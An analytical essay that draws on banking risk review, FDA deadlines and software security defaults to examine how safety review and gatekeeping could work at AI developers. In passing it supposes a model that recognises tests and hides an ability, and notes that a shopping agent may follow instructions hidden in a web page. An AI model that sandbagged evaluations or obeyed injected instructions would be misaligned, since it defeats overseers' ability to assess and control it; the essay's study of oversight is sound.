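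The later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), found that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than the interviews with office workers that a refusal can cause evasion. But the cut-off still stopped most of the applications it was meant to stop, since only about 16% of those that failed at first had passed by the last entry. The refusals made the information less accurate, but they did not reduce the number of applications the bank saw, because officers could not make a loan without using the system.

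An AI developer could create the same problem with an online form used to decide which features need a safety review. If a product manager can see that answering "yes" to a question about customer data triggers a three-week review, she can go back and answer "no". She will be more tempted if the company tightens its criteria but keeps her launch date the same, as the bank did with its targets.

### Repeating a test and reporting the best result

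The bank's computer always gave the same rating for the same figures, so the officer had to change something to get a different rating. An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so a team can repeat a test without changing anything and may get a better score by luck.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy safety test. If a team runs five independent tests, the model has about a 41% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). By reporting only the best run, the team makes a dangerous model about four times as likely to pass without falsifying any result.

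Running the test five times would help the reviewers if they saw every result. They could require at least three passes, which the dangerous model would achieve less than 1% of the time. A safe model that passes each test 90% of the time would meet that requirement over 99% of the time. If reviewers required all five passes, that safe model would fail 41% of the time.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. If all five use similar questions, they will tend to make the same mistake, so repeating them will change the odds less. If a model can recognise tests and hide an ability, it may pass every time, and even a complete record of the results will look reassuring.

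The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. If a team can ask five people in turn, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous feature, the team has a 41% chance of getting it approved. A team that knows which reviewer is the most lenient can go straight to that person.

### Deciding that the rule does not apply

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without a *system card*, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When the models came to ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems added that GPT-4.1 had no new modalities (types of input or output, such as sound) and did not surpass the company's o3 model, according to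 TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

It makes sense to spend less effort documenting a model that is weaker than one the company has already assessed, but whether a model is at the frontier depends on what one measures. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4.1 set a new record on a test of understanding long videos. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that it also scored 21.4 percentage points higher than the older GPT-4o on a set of software tasks. When GPT-4.1 launched, outsiders could not have compared it with o3, which OpenAI released two days later. o3 did get a system card, and OpenAI (2025) said that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results.

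A model that is less capable than the best one available can still be easier to misuse than the one it replaces. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's would not address the risk it reported.

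OpenAI's statement was about publishing a report, which is separate from testing. A company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on weak tests. The lack of a card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any testing, and there is no sign that its staff called the model "not frontier" to avoid a review. The researchers who criticised the release accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency. Without a card, though, outsiders had little way to tell whether OpenAI had tested the model well.

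OpenAI has since published safety results for smaller releases too. In October 2026 it issued *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to two existing models, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

The GPT-4.1 decision was public, so people could argue with it. They seldom can when a product manager decides that her feature is a "minor update". An auditor may be able to disprove a false statement that a feature needs no review, but can only disagree with a generous interpretation of "minor".

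### Changing the threshold or the measure

Silicon Valley Bank changed how it calculated risk in 2022 after repeatedly exceeding its own limits. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of the failure in April.

The bank had invested its customers' deposits largely in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. A bank can offset part of the loss if its depositors leave their money in low-interest accounts, because it then pays them less than the market rate. The longer it assumes they will stay, the smaller its risk appears.

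For example, suppose a bank owes depositors $90 and owns $100 of securities that lose 5% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. If it assumes the deposits will stay for about two years, it estimates a gain of roughly $1.80 from paying below-market interest, for a net loss of $3.20. If it assumes four years, with the same securities and deposits, the estimated gain is $3.60 and the net loss is only $1.40.

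Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change in April 2022, after exceeding its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Based on a consultant's study and its own analysis, it began assuming that deposits would last longer, which lowered its measured risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, calls the change poorly supported. The bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown quickly, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. It was also removing hedges, investments that would have protected it if rates rose. Even with the new assumption, the bank later exceeded its limit again.

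The bank then did something similar with another test, of whether it could meet withdrawals during a 30-day crisis. At the end of August 2022 it was about $18 billion short. In October, managers changed two sets of assumptions, which cut the estimated need for cash by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Managers were also taking real steps to raise money, and the Federal Reserve could not establish why they made the changes. But the Federal Reserve objected to changing a model's assumptions as a way to get back within limits.

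Managers and supervisors also classified the 30-day shortfall as "operational", although the review concluded that it broke a federal regulation and required immediate action. According to Bloomberg Law, the bank left its long-term measure of interest-rate risk out of its annual report in February 2023, without explanation, after including it for ten years.

Loan officers could change a customer's figures, but only senior managers could change how Silicon Valley Bank measured risk. The managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no adjustment for risk. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's financial risk group "acted more in collaboration than as an effective challenge" to them. Working cooperatively with the risk staff evidently did not stop managers from adopting weak assumptions.

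AI developers are in a similar position, because they write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. Many revisions will be improvements, since researchers are still learning how to test for dangerous abilities. Raising a threshold just after a model has reached it is more suspicious. One way to judge such a change is to ask whether the company would have lowered the threshold on equally strong evidence.

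### Remedies and what they cost

A company can record every test and every change to a form. These records would expose both the loan officer's five entries and the team that reported the best of five runs. Storing them costs little, but somebody has to read them. The European bank's risk managers had a complete log of entries and rarely used it. Once employees know about a log, they may put the false figure in their first entry, where it is harder to detect.

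Logging evaluation runs at an AI developer could discourage useful tests. Engineers run many evaluations just to find faults in a model or in the test itself, and they may run fewer if every failure could delay a launch. The company could ask teams to declare in advance which runs will count towards the review, and keep the others available to auditors. But teams would then have to settle the test's design before they know how well it works.

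When someone else runs the tests, the team that wants to launch no longer chooses the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Outside testers need time and access to a confidential model, and they may know less than its builders about how to bring out its abilities. A developer that can choose among testers and withhold results it dislikes can still select a favourable one. Banks can use a similar check by having a human risk manager examine loans near the cut-off, which seems to reduce defaults but takes more staff time than an automatic rating.

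Exemptions need a different check, because there may be no test to record. Reviewers could examine a random sample of the releases that teams classified as minor. If a team wrongly exempts five releases and each has a 20% chance of selection, reviewers will examine at least one of them about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Most sampled releases will probably be harmless, so reviewers will spend much of their time confirming that teams were right.

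When a company changes how it measures something, it can report results from both the old and new methods for a while. Silicon Valley Bank's board could have used such a comparison to see how much of the improvement came from the new assumption. But reporting both takes extra work, and the company has to keep explaining results from a method it may have good reasons to abandon.

None of these checks removes the motive to give reviewers false information. Berg and colleagues advise banks either to fix skewed incentives or to have robust ways to detect false information. Changing the incentives can be expensive. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David studied a bank that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Officers made 31% more loans, and the default rate rose by 28%. A bank that went back to fixed salaries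 could expect fewer bad loans but also less business. An AI developer that stopped rewarding product managers for launching on time would probably face a similar trade-off, with more honest submissions but slower launches.

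## What an independent reviewer with power to refuse catches

A bank can keep paying loan officers for volume if it also gives someone with different incentives the power to refuse their riskier loans. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied a major European bank that did this with mortgages. When a risk manager had to approve a loan, the default rate fell by more than half. Officers could avoid the review, but most of the loans that should have gone to a risk manager were sent to one.

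### How the bank reviewed mortgages

The working version of the study, Berg (2014), covers 76,372 loan applications from February 2008 to September 2011. For each, a loan officer entered the customer's details into a computer, which calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and a *loan-to-value ratio*, the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If the rating and ratio together were safe enough, the officer could approve the loan without a second person. About 11% of applications were riskier and needed a risk manager's approval. The computer rejected fewer than 1% outright.

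The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They received the officer's documents electronically and discussed them by email and telephone, usually reaching a decision within a day or two. Each risk manager covered particular branches, so an officer always dealt with the same person. Officers' pay depended on how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary. If too many customers defaulted, the bank blamed the risk managers. But they could not protect themselves by refusing everything, because they had implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications.

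In one case, a couple in their forties with no savings and two expensive car loans wanted to buy an old house. Nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed, and the risk manager refused the loan. In another, the application counted an applicant's rental income twice. But risk managers also approved loans that looked poor on paper. A couple on fixed-term contracts, also with no savings, asked for €500,000. The risk manager requested their CVs, saw top grades from top universities, and concluded that they would probably keep earning enough to repay.

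### Measuring the effect on defaults

The bank reviewed the riskier loans, so comparing them directly with other loans would be misleading. About 3.2% of reviewed loans defaulted within two years, compared with 2.8% of those that officers granted alone. To find out what the review achieved, Berg needed to know how many of the reviewed loans would have defaulted without it.

A change in the bank's rules helped. Until April 2009, only loans for more than 100% of the home's value needed approval. From May 2009, the bank also required it for customers rated 6 to 8 who borrowed 90–100% of the value, and for those rated 8 who borrowed 72–90%. The default rates for loans of 90–100% were:

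| Customer's rating | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Did the new rule require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | No |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | No |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Yes |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Yes |

Defaults fell even where the rule stayed the same, partly because the economy improved. Berg therefore used a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The default rate for customers rated 5 fell by 53%. The same proportional fall would have brought the rate for customers rated 6 to about 6.6%, but it was actually 2.5%, about 60% lower.

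Berg's full analysis used all 31,603 loans the bank granted and gave almost the same answer. The odds of default fell by about 60% more for the affected loans than for the others, whether or not he adjusted for differences such as customer age and loan size. Default rates in both groups were roughly flat before May 2009, which matters because the method would mislead if they had already been changing differently. The fall was also sudden, so a gradual economic recovery is an unlikely explanation.

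Berg also used a regression discontinuity design, the method that revealed manipulation among the consumer loan officers. From May 2009, customers who borrowed 90–100% of the home's value needed approval if their rating was 6 but not if it was 5. Before the change, customers rated 6 defaulted slightly more often than those rated 5, as expected from their riskier rating. Afterwards they defaulted less often. Berg estimated that review cut the odds of default at this threshold by about 66%.

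### Whether officers avoided the risk managers

An officer could avoid review by improving the customer's figures or slightly reducing the loan. If officers did this mainly for their worst applications, more of the loans just outside the reviewed group would be bad, which would make the risk managers look more effective than they were.

The bank's system kept the officers' first entries, so Berg could use them to classify each loan by whether it would have needed approval had nobody changed the figures. This lowered the estimated effect from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, which suggests that manipulation had slightly exaggerated the first estimate. The new estimate is also less certain and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

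The same calculation roughly measures coverage. Near the threshold, loans whose first entries called for review were about 90 percentage points more likely to receive it than loans whose first entries did not. This figure includes only loans the bank granted, so it leaves out customers who gave up or went elsewhere. Still, it is the most direct evidence so far on whether staff avoid a reviewer who can refuse them, and most staff at this bank did not avoid review.

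Several features of the bank's process may explain this. The computer decided which loans needed review, so an officer who wanted to avoid review had to falsify something or change the loan. Decisions came quickly from someone the officer knew, and most were favorable. A product manager can avoid a safety review more easily if she can decide that her feature is too minor to need one. An AI developer could remove some of that discretion by automatically sending reviewers any release that, for example, gives a model access to customers' accounts. Berg did not test which features of the process mattered, so the developer could not be sure that copying one of them would be enough.

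### Deterrence by expected review

In slides for a May 2014 talk in Chicago, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making a candidate a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more about the candidate than anyone else but had a different incentive. According to Berg, the advocate rarely had to defeat a candidate, because people who expected opposition put forward better ones. He thinks risk managers have a similar effect on loan officers.

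Suppose a loan officer earns €200 when the bank grants a loan, and preparing each application takes effort worth €60 to her. Without a reviewer, she gains €140 even from a weak application. If a reviewer refuses 80% of weak applications, she can expect only €40 from submitting one, which is less than her effort is worth, so she does better to drop the application or fix its problems.

This makes refusal rates hard to interpret. If officers submit 100 applications, of which 30 are weak, the reviewer will refuse 24 and approve six of the weak ones. If the officers instead hold back 25 of the weak ones, the reviewer will see only 75 applications, refuse four and approve one weak one. His refusal rate has fallen from 24% to about 5%, although he is just as strict and the bank makes fewer bad loans. A reviewer who approves almost everything out of laziness might have the same refusal rate. An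 auditor would have to check the quality of the applications each reviewer approved to tell them apart.

The risk managers at Berg's bank accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed. They refused rarely enough for officers to keep cooperating, but more often than the comparison with saints suggests. Refusals alone could have produced much or all of the improvement. Berg estimated that about 5% of the loans near the threshold would have defaulted without review, compared with 2.5% of those the risk managers approved. Out of 100 loans, that means five defaults without review and two among the 80 approved. Refusals would explain the whole difference if three of the 20 refused loans, or 15%, would have defaulted.

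To achieve this, risk managers would have to pick out loans six times as likely to default as the ones they approved. That seems possible if officers overlooked problems as obvious as a house in need of repair. In his own calculation, Berg assumes that review reduced the number of loans by a third, which would imply a default rate of 10% for the refused loans, although his paper also gives 15%. Even at 10% over two years, the bank would probably have lost money on these loans. It expected to recover about 70% of a reviewed loan after a default, so it would have lost around 1.5% a year, compared with a typical margin of about 1%.

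Something besides refusals may have reduced the number of loans. About 43% of applications that needed no review led to a loan. If reviewed applications had been the same except that risk managers refused a fifth of them, about 34% would have led to a loan, but only 28% did. Officers may have withdrawn some weak applications, as the deterrence account predicts. But the customers also differed, and some may have found a loan elsewhere.

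Berg did rule out some other explanations. Review had much the same effect on experienced and inexperienced officers, so the risk managers' advantage was probably not experience. Review also did not help more with existing customers, whom officers might have wanted to please, than with new ones. That makes the difference in incentives the most likely cause, but Berg's slides list one of his main pieces of evidence for this explanation, the high acceptance rate, as work in progress. The study shows that review by someone with the power to refuse reduced defaults, but not how much of the reduction came from deterrence.

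Having somebody else check their work might have made loan officers careless or dishonest. Berg cites experiments by the economists Falk and Kosfeld in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled, and a study of small-business lending in which officers inflated their subjective assessments in response to internal controls. If any loan officers did become careless or dishonest, the benefits of review were much larger than the harm.

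A manager at an AI developer who expects a refusal can also improve her feature, abandon it, or hide it. Improving or abandoning it makes the company safer even if the safety team never refuses anything, but hiding it keeps the team from seeing it. The threat of refusal will do more good if problems are easier to fix than to hide. For instance, publishing the tests that a shopping agent must pass would let her fix its weaknesses before she submits it.

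### Risk officers at the top of a bank

A *chief risk officer* oversees the risks of a whole bank and seldom decides on individual loans. Studies of these officers are a weaker test of gatekeeping than Berg's, but the officers' role is closer to that of a safety executive at an AI developer.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 large US banks. Their index combines six facts: whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. They used pay as a proxy for power because a bank that pays its risk officer a small fraction of what it pays the chief executive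 probably doesn't let the risk officer overrule the chief executive.

The researchers compared the index with *tail risk*, which they measured as a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. For a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a loss of 4.1% to 4.4% instead. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

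Cautious banks may both employ powerful risk staff and take fewer risks, without one causing the other. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered large losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they strengthened them no more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. Stronger risk functions were still associated with lower risk. But a bank that becomes more cautious might hire better risk staff and cut its risks in the same year, and Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that this is very difficult to distinguish from an effect of the staff.

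The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to US rules requiring large banks to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had them. Risk fell in both groups after the law passed, but by no more in the banks that had to add one. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold for a risk committee were no safer than those just below it.

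In one version of the analysis, compulsory chief risk officers seemed to raise risk by an amount equal to 23% of the median. That result depends on four banks and disappears if the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 are left out. The researchers summarize a later version of the study, with data up to 2018, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They ran 120 variations of the analysis. The new positions significantly reduced risk in 3% of them, increased it in 14%, and had no significant effect in the other 83%.

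The two teams partly disagree because they measured different things:

| | Ellul and Yerramilli | Balasubramanyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they studied | How powerful and active the risk function was | Whether the bank had a risk committee or chief risk officer |
| Who counted as a chief risk officer | Anyone responsible for risk across the bank, including some chief credit or compliance officers | Only executives with "risk" in their title |
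| Why banks had one | Mostly by choice | Because the law required it |
| Main comparison | 72 banks over 16 years | 14 banks that had to add a committee and four that had to add an officer, against banks that already had them |

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that they may have got this result because a bank that appoints a risk officer only to meet a requirement can give the officer no real power, though they note that regulators supervise these banks closely. Another possible explanation is that some banks responded to better oversight by taking more risk and others by taking less. With only 14 banks in the main comparison, the study could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found.

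The two results are compatible if a risk function's power matters more than its existence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research that supports this, which found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. For AI developers, this suggests that a law requiring each company to name a safety officer would achieve little by itself, because a company could comply without changing any release.

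Risk officers can also make their colleagues less careful. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) tried to explain why banks bought many more complex, untested derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They argue that many of these officers favored derivatives because they wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell suggests that other managers also had less reason to police their own behavior once they believed that someone senior was already managing the risk.

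Berg's deterrence account predicts the opposite, but the loan officers knew that a particular person would examine a particular loan and could refuse it. A trader who hears that the bank now has a chief risk officer might never meet him. An engineer might likewise become less careful because her company has a well-known safety team, especially if she doesn't expect that team to examine her work.

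### Review under a deadline

Reviewers with the power to refuse may use it less carefully when time runs out. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs to deadlines, in return for fees from the companies that make them. The agency can still refuse a drug, but it has to justify any delay.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the effect of these deadlines in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They collected approval times for every new type of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They looked at how the timing changed after 1992, then checked which drugs later had safety problems. They counted a drug as having a problem if it or a form of it left the market, or if it received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind of label.

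According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA approved 97 drugs close to their deadlines and 216 at other times. Severe safety problems later emerged with 14% of the drugs approved close to their deadlines and 3% of the others. Of the 21 drugs that left the market or received a black box warning, the FDA had approved 14 within two months of the deadline.

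The deadline may not have caused these problems. Drugs with confusing or worrying test results take longer to review, so they are more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. They might have caused just as much harm if the FDA had spent another two months on each. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could identify a single drug for which extra time would have made the difference.

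FDA staff also disputed the data, writing to the journal that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that correcting the errors weakened the result. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and said the pattern remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems later. Other researchers found no link between the total length of a review and serious side effects after accounting for factors such as how novel the drug was. That doesn't contradict Carpenter's finding, because a quick review of a simple drug may be adequate even if a rushed decision at the end of a difficult review is not.

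An AI developer can create the same pressure by announcing a launch date before the safety review is complete. Most of the staff will then be waiting for the reviewers, who have to choose between approving a model they are unsure about and delaying everyone. A company could reduce the pressure by waiting until the review is finished to set a date, or by agreeing beforehand not to launch if the review is unfinished. Either way, it would risk a competitor launching first. OpenAI, by contrast, does not require its leadership to wait for the advisory group.

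### What refusing can cost the reviewer

The risk managers at Berg's bank had little to lose by refusing a loan, because their salaries were fixed and the bank expected them to object. A senior risk officer who objects to the chief executive's strategy is in a much weaker position, because the chief executive may be able to dismiss him.

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. HBOS's chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said he lost his job for raising these concerns, and that his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk management.

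HBOS disagreed. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations at the bank's request and did not support them, though KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so not fully independent. Crosby said that Moore had lost his post in a reorganization, and the regulator had accepted the bank's changes to its risk staff as appropriate. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the regulator shortly after Moore's evidence became public, but continued to deny the allegations.

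In its April 2013 report on why HBOS failed, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the bank's central risk function was weak because of how the bank had designed it. Risk staff had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. The function's successive heads lacked experience in risk management and knew that their future promotions would probably come from other parts of the bank.

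The Commission's report supports Moore's general claim that the bank did not take its risk staff seriously, but it does not settle why he was dismissed. It is also unclear whether listening to him would have saved HBOS. His job was mainly to make sure the bank followed regulations, including those on selling to customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies.

Whichever account of the dismissal is right, other risk staff could reasonably have concluded that it was dangerous to object. A reviewer in that position has more incentive to approve than to refuse, because everyone can see the revenue lost when he blocks a profitable product, but nobody can see a disaster he prevented. He may start approving proposals he would once have refused, while the company still appears to have an independent check.

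A company can protect reviewers by requiring the board's consent to dismiss them or cut their pay, and by letting them take disagreements to the board themselves. These protections also make it harder to remove a reviewer who is incompetent or needlessly obstructive. Anthropic's separate reporting channel protects employees who complain about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it would give less protection to an officer in dispute with the chief executive.

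### Why AI releases are harder to judge than loans

Risk managers can learn from their mistakes because loans default often and for familiar reasons. By 2011, the bank in Berg's study could examine hundreds of defaults and see which kinds of customers it had misjudged. Reviewers at an AI developer may have to judge a model with abilities no earlier model had, so they may have no comparable case to learn from.

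It would also be much harder to measure how well AI safety reviewers did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that review has halved the loan default rate, from 5% to 2.5%, researchers need about 900 loans with review and 900 without. If one AI release in 1,000 causes a severe accident, and review halves that risk, they would need about 47,000 releases with review and as many without. No developer makes anywhere near that many major releases, so years without an accident would not show that its review worked.

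Developers could instead study smaller failures, such as when users get around a model's filters or a company has to withdraw or repair a feature after launch. Users get around filters much more often than models contribute to catastrophes. A developer could change which features need approval, as the bank did in May 2009, and compare how often each kind of feature fails before and after. It could also count the features that teams withdrew or improved before review, which would help separate the effect of deterrence from that of refusals.

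A reviewer who catches these smaller failures might not catch the most dangerous ones. Berg's risk managers worked from the same documents as the loan officers, and often only had to be willing to notice what was already in them. An incentive to look for problems will likewise help an AI reviewer when a product team has ignored a bad test result, but it will help much less if the model has concealed an ability during testing.

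## What safety staff gain and lose by acting as helpers

A safety team can join a project before there is anything to refuse. Suppose the engineers building the shopping agent meet a safety engineer in their first week. She offers them a payment component that asks the customer to confirm every purchase, and they use it because writing their own would take two weeks. By the time the agent is ready for review, she has known about it for months and one of its dangers is gone. If the engineers notice another danger, they may tell her, because she has been useful and they don't expect her to block the launch.

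The case for safety staff acting as helpers is that they arrive early with tools colleagues want anyway, they make the safe way of working the easy way, and colleagues tell them about problems they would have hidden from a gatekeeper. The danger is that after months of working with a team, a safety engineer may want the team's AI agent to launch as much as the team does.

Netflix's security team moved towards this approach. In its early days, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the team would pick an application at random, find a batch of bugs and send the manager a report asking for fixes. It later focused on automation, long-term relationships with engineers, and *secure defaults*, protections that apply unless someone deliberately removes them. On a recruitment page, Netflix describes the team's job as creating guardrails rather than "gates that would limit speed and innovation".

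### A secure default from code to deployment

Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, compares software to an extension cord. A cord with a plug at each end would carry electricity, but anyone who plugged it into the wall first would be holding live metal prongs. Putting a socket on one end prevents many shocks that a warning label probably would not.

Suppose an engineer at Google wants to add a search box that finds a customer's past orders. Her program has to put the customer's words into a database command. If she does this carelessly, an attacker can type his own command into the box and the database will run it. Programmers call this SQL injection. A similar mistake in displaying the results, known as cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in another customer's browser.

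Companies usually teach engineers to avoid these mistakes and ask reviewers to look for any that remain. But a large program may have 1,000 places where an engineer could make one. If she gets each place right 99.9% of the time, she still has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Google changed its tools so that engineers would not have to remember to handle untrusted text safely. As *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* explains, the tools for querying one of its main databases accept only a special type of text, which an engineer can build only from trusted sources such as fixed text in her own program. If she inserts a customer's words directly into the command, her code will not compile, so she cannot release it until she supplies those words separately, as data. Google has similar types for web pages, and templates that make untrusted text harmless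 before displaying it.

A second engineer then reviews her code. An approved build system turns it into a finished program and attaches a record of where the code came from. When she deploys it, Google's production systems check the record. For sensitive roles, they typically won't run a program unless the approved build system built it from reviewed code. In an emergency, engineers can use a "break-glass" procedure to change a live system directly, but it leaves a record for auditors.

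According to Google's *Secure by Design*, the launch review can be automatic if a developer has used one of Google's recommended web frameworks. Through the framework, the security team can also see which protections her application uses. Goryczka's *Security Signals* describes how Google combines this information with data on who owns each service and how sensitive it is. The security team can then find an unprotected application without waiting for its owners to report it.

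About ten years before the 2024 article, Google found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. It now finds a handful a year across all the applications built on its secure frameworks. *Secure by Design* gives an even lower average of less than one report a year over three years for hundreds of applications. These are Google's own counts, they include only flaws that someone found, and they have no comparison group. But reports fell while Google was adding applications and paying outsiders more to find flaws, so the frameworks' defaults very probably prevented many of them.

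Google's security team says it wants to replace "No" with "Yes! The secure way is…", but the engineer in this example is still refused when the compiler rejects unsafe code or the production system rejects an unreviewed program. These refusals are quick, apply to everyone, and come with another way to finish the job, which the loan officers who altered customers' figures did not have.

Human experts are still involved, and *Safe Coding* describes how they concentrate on the few components that everything else relies on. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Google argues that even an expensive check of these components can be worthwhile, because every application built on them benefits. Some older code is still exempt from the new rules, which accounts for part of the remaining risk.

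### Why engineers choose the safe way, and when they can't

Engineers at Netflix adopted a safer system largely because it was faster. Thomas (2022), in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, recalls that the security team had too many requirements for the applications used in film production, and that checklists made this worse. The team realised that a reliable login system would reduce much of an application's risk at once. An engineer using a gateway called Wall-E and other automation could take a typical application from an empty project to the internet in under ten minutes, usually without a manual security review.

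*The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix as saying that its security team's system became popular because it saved days or even weeks on each application, and that developers "didn't necessarily care" that its original purpose was security. Netflix engineers were delayed if they avoided the security team's system, whereas the manager deciding whether to mention her small feature faced a delay if she asked the safety team.

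Thomas lists several ways this can go wrong. Netflix built a secure storage service that failed because it didn't solve the problem developers had. Teams that have to work differently from everyone else can quickly feel alienated. If a team declines to use the secure system and something goes wrong, the company has to decide whether the security team is still responsible.

AI developers can use defaults for many everyday controls, as OpenAI does with its restricted sandboxes. Databases have strict rules about which part of a message is a command, so Google could build tools that enforce them. But a language model processes its instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words, so no compiler can guarantee that a shopping agent will ignore an instruction hidden in a page. No default setting reveals whether a new model can help someone make a weapon, either. The teams working on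 the most capable models are probably the most likely to need something the defaults don't offer. Defaults could free reviewers from routine cases, but somebody would still have to judge the unusual ones.

### External approval in software companies

Many companies require an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes to their software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research programme on software delivery, examined whether this helps. Almost 1,000 people answered its survey that year, most of them engineers or managers in the technology industry. DORA sorted their teams into four groups by speed and reliability. These are the typical answers in the top and bottom groups:

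| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that cause a failure | 0–15% | 46–60% |

DORA found that respondents whose organisations required external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and it found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that approval could cause more failures, because engineers who have to wait release more changes at once. If each change has a 5% chance of breaking something, a release that combines 20 independent changes has about a 64% chance of containing at least one fault. The total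 number of faults is the same as if the engineers had released each change separately, but now they have to work out which of the 20 caused the failure.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. Approval boards would then help teams improve how they work and advise on major business decisions. DORA's current guide, *Streamlining change approval*, repeats the finding about external approval. A company that keeps its board can still benefit from making the approval steps clear. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved, and were confident of getting a timely answer, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

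The survey doesn't show that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so unreliable software may have led to the boards. The answers are also self-reported, mostly by people who have to wait for approval. About 56% of respondents worked in software development or in running software systems, and only 1% worked in information security. DORA also says its earlier research linked heavy approval to *lower* failure rates, but this is probably a slip, because it goes on to say that the earlier research found no such benefit.

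In this survey, a failure is a change that degrades a service and needs a remedy, such as a patch or a return to the previous version. In PortSwigger's *Netflix security engineer discusses what goes on behind the scenes*, William Bengtson says his colleagues are free to release a change at 5pm on a Friday, at the risk of taking the service down, as long as they accept responsibility for the result. That policy can be reasonable when the worst likely outcome is that customers can't watch films for an evening.

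An AI developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot feature in much the same way, so DORA's advice may suit many small releases. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies other people have made. The survey also provides little evidence about rare disasters. If 15% of a team's changes fail, and a board prevents one catastrophic change in every 1,000, the failure rate falls only to 14.9%. No respondent would notice the difference, even though that one refusal might justify all the delay.

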